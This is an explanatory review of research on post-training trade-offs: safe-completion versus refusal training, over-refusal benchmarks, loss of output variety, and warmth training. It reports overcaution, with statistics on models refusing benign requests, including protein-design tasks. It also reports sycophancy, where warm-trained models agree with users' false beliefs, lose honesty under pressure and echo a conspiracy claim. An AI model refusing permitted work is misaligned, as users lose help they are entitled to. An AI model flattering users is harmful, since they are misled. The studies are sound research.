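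Discrimination varied much more between models than between prompts. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the three closed models received only about 30 requests each, while the open ones received 850. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured discrimination only through refusals, but a model may detect that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Zhu and colleagues used probes to show this happening after reasoning training. The section on capacity describes the internal direction that controls refusal.

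### The conflict in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes an early measurement of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, from an experiment that shows where the conflict comes from. Anthropic had crowdworkers produce two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, they asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response.

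Bai and colleagues then trained preference models, the equivalent of InstructGPT's reward model, to predict these choices. A preference model trained mainly on one quality scored well below the 50% expected from guessing on the other, so it must have learned a rule that favored the wrong response. For example, preferring the response that does what the person asked works well for essay requests, but it favors the harmful response when someone asks for help planning a bank robbery.

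Training on both sets together removed much of the conflict. Larger preference models did better on both and depended less on the ratio between them. Assistants trained with the mixed preferences were very helpful, and they were much less harmful than assistants trained for helpfulness alone. Presumably the network learned from the mixed data which kind of request calls for which rule.

Bai and colleagues pointed out a weakness in their harmlessness data. Crowdworkers picked the worse response, so the model learned what to avoid but learned little about what a good response to a dangerous request looks like.

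### Scoring the answer instead of the decision

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) use two questions that ask for the same information about the electrical circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic material to show how this can fail. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained with refusals, gave full specifications when the question resembled an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was blunter.

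Better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests would not entirely solve this problem, because the question is dual-use. A fireworks technician and an attacker could both send it, word for word. If the model can only answer in full or refuse, any policy will either help the attacker or refuse the technician.

OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is safe-completion training. It scores what the response contains instead of whether the model made the right choice between complying and refusing:

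1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy. It chooses between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe results.
2. SFT teaches the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, without the policy text.
3. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores each response's safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, with partial marks for minor violations. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn helpfulness by doing the task or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something useful.
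4. The final reward is the product of the two scores, *r* = *h* · *s*.

Because the two scores are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other. Some invented scores for a dual-use question show this.

| Response | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operating details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with some risky details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
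| General guidance only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. This partial help was the best response, but refusal training did not allow for it. The technician still got less help than o3 gave.

This eases the conflict only where a safe and useful answer exists. In Ouyang and colleagues' example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. Training can reward a polite refusal that offers alternatives, but that counts as helpful only because the definition of help has changed.

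OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The policy used to depend on whether the user asked for instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model may now give general answers to some questions that were formerly forbidden, such as how car thieves usually operate.

### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both versions had the same architecture, pretraining and other post-training data, and received the same amount of safety training. Automatic graders then scored their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

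The safe-completion model was safer than the comparison model on dual-use prompts. The two were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Graders also scored the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4. The safe-completion model scored slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on malicious ones.

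That last gain is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain two points on this scale while still declining the request. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and concrete alternatives can score 3. The benign prompts matter most for measuring over-refusal, and the gain on those was small. A more useful result came from a separate set of 620 prompts on biological risk, some of which were harmless questions that only sounded dangerous. The two versions were equally safe on this set, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

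The graders judged safety by the same kind of policy that had guided the training, which could have favoured the new method. As a check, human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

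The refusal-trained version is a good control by the standard in the first section. The experiment is decent evidence that a developer can replace refusal training with something safer on dual-use prompts and at least as helpful elsewhere. It doesn't show whether the new examples or the new reward caused the difference. It also compares only one pair of models, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Another limitation is that OpenAI chose the prompts and wrote the grading rules. In Yuan and colleagues' other comparison, GPT-5 was 9 points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but this is weaker evidence about the method because those two models differ in many other ways.

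*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive alternatives, describes a growing body of similar post-training work that rewards explanations and safer options over bare refusals.

### Both errors in current models

The older tests of over-refusal have become too easy. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave several of them to six commercial models, which scored close to the maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page also lists the best-known test, which pairs harmless prompts with unsafe lookalikes, as saturated.

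Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a newer measure, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on December 1, 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index combines adapted versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new test of whether refusals withstand common tricks. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page. The index averages the percentage of harmful requests refused and the percentage of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals.

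A single score of this kind can hide a trade-off. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7, and so would a model that refused 90% and answered 98%. Anyone choosing between them needs both percentages. The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so a high score would not show that a model handles harder dual-use questions well, like the one about pyrotechnics, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

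In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts and gave them to 19 models in May 2026. Each set applies the same task to three targets in turn: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Individual models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

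Nine of the models refused at least 95% of a separate set of clearly dangerous prompts. The same nine refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of benign prompts, according to the leaderboard on Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* site. At least in this field, then, the two refusal rates have no fixed relationship, and a model can refuse nearly all clearly dangerous prompts while still answering almost all benign ones.

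Newer models can be worse at distinguishing risky prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues measured the gap between each model's refusal rates on riskier and benign prompts, and this gap was 65% smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions. Opus 4.7 refused more benign prompts without refusing more dual-use ones, which is a worse tradeoff than the move from A to B in the example above. However, it is debatable whether a model should refuse dual-use protein tasks at all, since vaccine and antidote research often involves the same targets.

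### Why released models can't isolate fine-tuning

Some refusals may come from the service used to access a model rather than from the model itself. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute this pattern more to the service than to the models' weights. They also varied the system prompt for five models on 36 of the prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the others. A filter outside the model would produce the stability seen in the Anthropic models, although training might also make refusals this stable.

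This also affects the Safety Index. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. These conditions realistically reflect what a motivated attacker would face, but the comparison is between complete products and models alone.

Released models also differ in size, pretraining data and their developers' policies. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier study of 32 models in which the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests. This could have happened because safety training made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just because cautious developers set a lower threshold for refusing.

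A cleaner test would train two copies of the same checkpoint, only one of them with refusal examples, and run both without outside filters. Researchers could vary the system prompt to move each copy's threshold for refusing, and plot how often it refuses harmful requests against how often it refuses harmless ones. If the two curves matched, refusal training would have moved only the threshold. If the refusal-trained copy refused fewer harmless requests while refusing the same share of harmful ones, it would have learned to tell the two apart better.

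## Does post-training reduce variety and creativity?

Unlike over-refusal, which can be seen in a single answer, a loss of variety shows up only when people ask for the same thing many times. If five users ask a post-trained model for a joke about coffee, all five may get the one where the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Each answer is fine on its own. The pretraining data included plenty of other coffee jokes, but the model now rarely produces them. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse or diversity collapse.

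### Variety, originality and quality

Variety across repeated answers is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, while variety across users is how much the results differ between people with their own prompts and backgrounds. A model that offers everyone the same ten jokes gives varied answers, but its users all end up with the same material.

Originality and quality belong to single answers. A random string of words is original but bad, and a well-told cliché is good but unoriginal.

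Creativity can increase while variety decreases. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar.

More variety isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* counts a model as collapsed only if its answers are more alike than those in the data it should match. Some models are too varied by that standard, and SFT can bring both kinds of model closer to the data's level of variety.

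### Why reinforcement learning narrows the answers

A reward model scores each answer separately. The score is the same whether the language model gives that answer once or a thousand times, so nothing in the reward discourages repetition.

The KL penalty does discourage it, up to a point. As in Cho and colleagues' theorem, the best policy under a penalty of strength β reweights the original probabilities by reward:

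$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities. But probability depends exponentially on reward, so when β is small, a modest difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to a further cause, which is that human raters like familiar text. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the original model finds probable, *r* = *r*<sub>true</sub> + α log π<sub>ref</sub>. Substituting this into the formula gives

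$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer, even when all are equally good.

Suppose that a model knows three coffee jokes and that β is 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| | Before RL | After RL, equal rewards | After RL, joke C scores 0.2 higher | After RL, equal quality but raters like familiar text (α = 0.2) |
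|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 50% | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Joke B | 30% | 30% | 13% | 17% |
| Joke C | 20% | 20% | 65% | 5% |
| Chance that two answers match | 38% | 38% | 49% | 64% |

When C is slightly better, its share more than triples, and halving β would raise it to 93%. Users get better jokes but hear the same ones more often. In the last column, the repetition doesn't improve quality, because the three jokes are equally good and A has the largest share only because it is the most familiar.

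*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether raters have this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to score the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so part of this preference may be for better writing. The formula also can't use these estimates directly, because they are based on the average probability per token, and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The bias is probably real, but how much narrowing it causes is unknown. It also can't directly explain narrowing during SFT, which uses no ratings.

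### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage of training in Olmo 3, using the models with 7 billion parameters. All three lines of development start from the same base model:

- **Think** had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards.
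- **Instruct** started from Think's SFT checkpoint. It had more SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed, followed by DPO and RL.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to RL.

Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics and story writing, and drew 16 answers to each prompt. They compared only the final answers, without the chains of thought, and measured variety in four ways. The first measure counts distinct word sequences. The second averages the distances between vectors that represent the answers' meanings. The third checks whether answers imply or contradict each other. The fourth, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different answers, which ranges from 1, when all are identical, to 16, when they are unrelated.

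The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT. Instruct appears to have lost less at that stage because its SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, and restored some variety. DPO then removed most of what it had regained. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's narrow data, which came from only two teacher models. That is plausible, but Instruct also had a different starting point and answer format. A clean test would train two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other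 with answers from many.

The RL stage had no KL penalty, so the formula above doesn't describe it directly. Its effect varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's variety fell during RL by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety, while Think gained a little variety on most tasks. A pass-or-fail reward gives every correct answer the same score, so it doesn't by itself favour one correct solution over another.

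RL-Zero kept its variety but learned much less than Think. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. RL-Zero may have kept its variety simply because training changed it less, which may also be why RL did less damage to safety.

Variety of wording is a misleading measure of variety of content. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

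### How much of the loss is fewer mistakes

Post-training can reduce variety by removing errors, such as five different wrong answers to the same sum, and losing that variety does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only, on six tasks with automatic checks. Part of the loss remained because correct answers had also become less varied, and the rest came from removing errors.

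Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 83% of the overall loss of variety on a test of following precise instructions, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on the programming test HumanEval. For MBPP, another programming test, Karouzos and colleagues report 38%, but their scores for the final Think model imply about 65%. All these shares are approximate because the base model's correct answers come only from problems it could solve, which are probably the easier ones.

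Losing variety among correct answers matters when a developer samples many answers and takes a vote. With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, voting raised the base model's score from 56.0% to 80.4% but added only 0.4 points to Think's. Think's single answers were still far better than the base model's votes, so the loss of variety was worthwhile there. The tradeoff was less clearly worthwhile on HumanEval. With one attempt per problem, Think beat Instruct by 87.7% to 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% of the problems and Think 95.7%.

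Reasoning before answering does not seem to cause most of the Think models' loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty chain of thought, which made them answer at once. They report that this restored no variety. That is right for most tasks, so most of the loss must lie in the weights. On the three summarization tasks, however, the final model's variety roughly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32 on one and from 0.09 to 0.22 and 0.17 on the others. The summaries also got much worse. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a model acting as judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the added variety may therefore just reflect the drop in quality.

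### Differences between people

Sampling one prompt repeatedly can't show whether a model represents different kinds of people. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested this, on models that are now old, by simulating 150 people and asking each one twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk". If one simulated person's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different simulated people, the group consists of random variation around a single shared view. Among real people, one person's answers differ less from each other than from another person's.

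None of the ten models came close to human diversity on this task or on a second task about which animals or politicians are alike. Models trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than comparable models without that training. The comparison is loose because some pairs came from different developers and shared only a base model.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. For each response, they measured the probability that a model gave to what the participant did. Base models predicted responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for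 reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small but consistent across three model families.

The gap has grown in Alibaba's Qwen series, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

Mode collapse can't be the whole explanation. If post-training had only made the models more certain, their top choice would still match the most common human response as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and post-training rewards correct answers, so a model can't both give the right answer and imitate a person who gets it wrong. This is a conflict over what the answer should be, like the one between helpfulness and harmlessness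 in the grocery-store example.

A different training goal reverses the effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the same data, became 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people on tasks it hadn't trained on. Telling a model the participant's age, gender, nationality and other details in the prompt had a much smaller effect, changing its predictions of individuals by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

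### Getting variety back

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers, each with a probability, and then draw from that list. In creative writing, this raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes, from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less on larger models, where more elaborate versions raised it.

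The stated probabilities may contribute little. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, nearly as high, although for stories a plain list did no better than ordinary prompting. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on questions with many valid answers, the method did about as well as or worse than a prompt that asks for all possible answers at once.

Either way, the weights didn't change, so the model could still produce varied output, but ordinary prompts didn't bring it out. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the collapse with inference-time changes alone. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that turning off reasoning doesn't fix it.

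Other researchers change the training or the finished model. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, optimize for both the quality of answers and the differences in meaning between them, to address the problem that a reward model scores each answer separately. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, take answers from the base model, have the post-trained model rewrite them, filter out unsafe or unresponsive ones, and use the rest to build preference pairs for DPO. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts selected layers of the pretrained network back into the finished model. This method is related to weight averaging, the crude method that worked best in early research on the alignment tax.

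Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, teach a model when to loosen up:

1. A base model and its post-trained version write an answer together. The base model supplies words where many continuations are plausible, and the post-trained model supplies the predictable words and the punctuation.
2. Special markers surround the passages from the base model.
3. The post-trained model trains on 12,000 of these marked answers, using LoRA. Afterwards it inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them.

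The table compares five models before and after this training. GPT-5 mini rated how much the stories differed in plot, how coherent they were, and how relevant they were to the prompt. A separate model trained on human preferences scored writing quality.

| Model | Variety of plot (higher is more varied) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 → 0.55 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
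| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.42 → 0.48 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 → 0.50 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 → 0.48 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Coherence and relevance fell for all five models, with relevance falling by half a point on average, so Sahu and colleagues are too generous when they say the method doesn't reduce quality. Writing quality rose for four of the models, so the stories were often better written but further from what the user asked for. Qwen3-32B had the worst results, gaining almost no variety of plot while its writing got worse. It was trained on another model's examples because Alibaba never released its base version.

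The markers themselves seem to help. Training on the same kind of text without them produced less coherent stories in all five models, perhaps because those models had no signal for where to make unusual choices and where to stay coherent.

A model's stories can remain alike in some ways even after training meant to preserve diversity. When asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the original Llama model began three times with the narrator waking to an eerie silence. Measures that compare words or overall meaning can miss this kind of pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and reports that both still lose variety under diversity-preserving methods. A preliminary explanation is that the model exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the training signal. For example, if raters slightly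 prefer hopeful endings, a method that rewards varied wording could produce many hopeful endings that differ only in wording.

Size doesn't solve the problem either. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that the loss of variety from SFT gets worse as models grow.

### Is helpfulness at odds with creativity?

Post-training clearly reduces variety, but its effect on the originality and quality of a single story is harder to judge. In a test by Karouzos and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to those from the base model 97% of the time. Base models have little training in following prompts, so this may reflect basic competence more than creative skill. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a contrary result from West and Potts (2025), who found that base models did better than their aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictability,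 including creative writing.

Few studies use human judges. For each of 50 topics, Sahu and colleagues showed three annotators five stories from the original Llama model beside five from the retrained one. The annotators found the retrained model more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the second result could be due to chance. They agreed on quality less than chance would predict, so Sahu and colleagues dropped that question. Because the annotators saw the stories in groups of five, variety within a group may have influenced their judgements of creativity, and the result can't show that any single story was more original. Neither this study nor Zhang and colleagues' human study compares a base model with its post-trained version.

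The evidence supports a conflict between variety and the way developers currently train for helpfulness. Helpfulness itself doesn't require sameness. A request for a story has many good answers, and someone who asks for ten shop names needs ten different ones. The more serious tension is between helping one user and serving many. If every user gets the single most popular story, each may be satisfied even though they all read the same thing, and developers can't detect this from ratings of individual answers.

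Variety may even help a model learn, because a model that tries several approaches has more chances to find one that earns a reward. Sahu and colleagues gave two versions of Qwen3-8B the same RL on mathematics problems. On AMC, a competition test from outside the training set, the ordinary version improved from 43.2% to 43.8% and the more varied one from 42.8% to 47.8%. On problems like those in training, however, both versions gained 3.5 points. The varied version had also received extra instruction data, which may explain part of its larger gain on AMC.

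## Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

Developers often train models to be friendly as well as useful, especially for companionship and advice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that five models all became less accurate after training for warmth, although a friendly answer can be just as correct as a blunt one. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning on the same kind of conversation without the warmth reduces accuracy about as much.

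### Five warmer models

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of ChatGPT's responses in the voice of a close, supportive friend and to keep every fact. They then trained five models, from Llama-8B up to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations with supervised fine-tuning. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

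The test questions covered trivia, popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and medicine. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it was right, so a chatty opening couldn't by itself turn a correct answer into an error. The errors could be serious. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces a warm model's reply to a question about whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina. The model invited the user to explore the history together, then wrote that many people believe he escaped.

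Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The rise was largest on medicine (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9). The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points fits only the worse conditions.

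The change in accuracy after warmth training differs widely between models, which the averages don't show. This table, from figures in the preprint, lists the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −0.2 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
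| Llama-70B | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

Llama-8B lost almost nothing on plain questions but 13 points when the user was sad. For Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, sadness made the loss smaller.

### How much of the loss is sycophancy?

Sycophancy here means agreeing with what a user believes, whether or not it is true. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it by adding a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'.

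Most of those 11 points reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than sycophancy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user stated no belief. Across all the emotional and social contexts, the preprint reports that gap as 7.6 points, so warmth added about 3.4 points to the effect of the false belief. On plain questions, it added less than two points on average. The training made three of the five models more sycophantic, but not Llama-70B or Mistral-Small.

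### What the four controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that fine-tuning had damaged the models' knowledge or reasoning, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. Scores mostly held. The main exception was Llama-8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU, while GPT-4o lost two points on the same test. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Qwen-32B, which had some of the worst losses on the free-text questions, scored slightly higher on MMLU and the same on GSM8K. This suggests that its disposition changed more than its capability, and that it still had the knowledge but stated it less reliably in conversation. However, the general tests also used different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering in free text.

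Warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained more errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, the rise in errors shrank from 7.43 to 6.99 points, so length explains very little of it.

Refusals could account for a little more of the increase in errors. The researchers left most refusals out of the scoring, and the preprint reports that Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical questions before warmth training and 50 after. The warm version therefore attempted some questions that the original had refused. Even if it got all of these wrong, they would add only about four percentage points to its medical error rate.

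In the most informative control, GPT-4o rewrote the warm responses to be direct and neutral, and the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with these cold responses. On plain questions, Qwen-32B lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, Llama-70B gained 7.1, and GPT-4o stayed close to its original level. This suggests that the warm models lost accuracy because of the tone of the responses, not because fine-tuning on these conversations is harmful in itself.

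But cold training might also teach a model to answer more directly, which could raise its score on factual questions and hide some of the damage caused by fine-tuning. The cold control shows that warm training is worse for accuracy than cold training, but not how either compares with training on responses in their original tone.

In the last control, Ibrahim and colleagues did no training and instead gave three original models a system prompt containing the same warmth instructions. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training. According to the preprint, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions but lost 3.7 when the user was both sad and mistaken. The weights didn't change, so forgetting can't explain the losses, and at least for Qwen, asking for warmth was enough to make some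 answers worse.

### The same corpus without the warmth

Shi and colleagues made the missing comparison. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and prepared three versions: one with ChatGPT's original responses, one with warm rewrites, and one with responses in a tone chosen to suit the request. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3-8B.

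The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points, first after training on unaltered responses and then after training on warm ones.

| Test (unaltered / warm) | Llama | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
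| **Mean of the last three** | −4 / −6 | −6 / −6 | −9 / −5 |

Fine-tuning on the unaltered responses reduced accuracy about as much as fine-tuning on the warm ones on most tests, and much more on some. It also made all three models less empathetic, as scored by GPT-4o on mental-health questions. Since these models became colder, warmth can't have caused their loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between the long, varied conversations used for training and the short factual tests.

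Llama's largest drop, 14 points on GSM8K, may partly reflect how the model set out its answers. It scored only 39% before fine-tuning, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured 77% for the same model. Shi and colleagues also found that a warm system prompt raised the score from 39% to 65%, and they suggest that the longer instructions helped the model organise its reasoning.

The unaltered responses are also an imperfect control, because a language model rewrote the warm ones and may have improved weak answers. That would make warmth look less harmful than it is. For a fairer control, the same model could paraphrase every response without changing its tone.

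### Matching the tone to the question

Shi and colleagues next asked whether training data whose tone suited each kind of prompt could preserve accuracy. They took 4,803 prompts from datasets covering mathematics, medicine, safety and emotional support, and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where a user might be wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support.

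The table gives percentages for the original model, the uniformly warm model and the model with a chosen tone, in that order. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, such as a request for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax.

| Test | Llama | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK (honesty) | 50 / 27 / 42 | 31 / 22 / 51 | 68 / 55 / 62 |
| Disagrees with the user's opinion | 4 / 4 / 10 | 6 / 6 / 8 | 4 / 6 / 6 |
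| Safe responses | 81 / 87 / 89 | 93 / 89 / 85 | 90 / 89 / 87 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 74 / 71 | 82 / 80 / 78 | 73 / 73 / 73 |
| MedQA | 59 / 59 / 55 | 66 / 68 / 64 | 68 / 66 / 64 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43 / 50 / 32 | 76 / 74 / 73 | 63 / 61 / 64 |

Both sets did less damage than the large corpus on many tests, including GSM8K, where no model lost more than four points. But choosing the tone didn't protect accuracy in general. All three models got worse at medicine, where they also scored below the uniformly warm versions. Llama lost 11 points on programming, and Qwen3 gave fewer safe responses.

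The honesty scores fit the paper's title poorly. Uniform warmth lowered them by 9 to 23 points in all three models, and the chosen tone scored higher in each. Tone may not be the only reason, since the firm examples also taught the models to correct mistaken users. Still, the drop is the kind of harm Ibrahim and colleagues describe, and it appears in data that Shi and colleagues designed to fit the tests.

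This experiment can't confirm that mismatched data caused the earlier losses. The new dataset is less than a third of the size, GPT-4o wrote all its answers, and many of its prompts come from the training portions of the tests. Any of these differences could have reduced the losses. The experiment also had no version with an unaltered tone.

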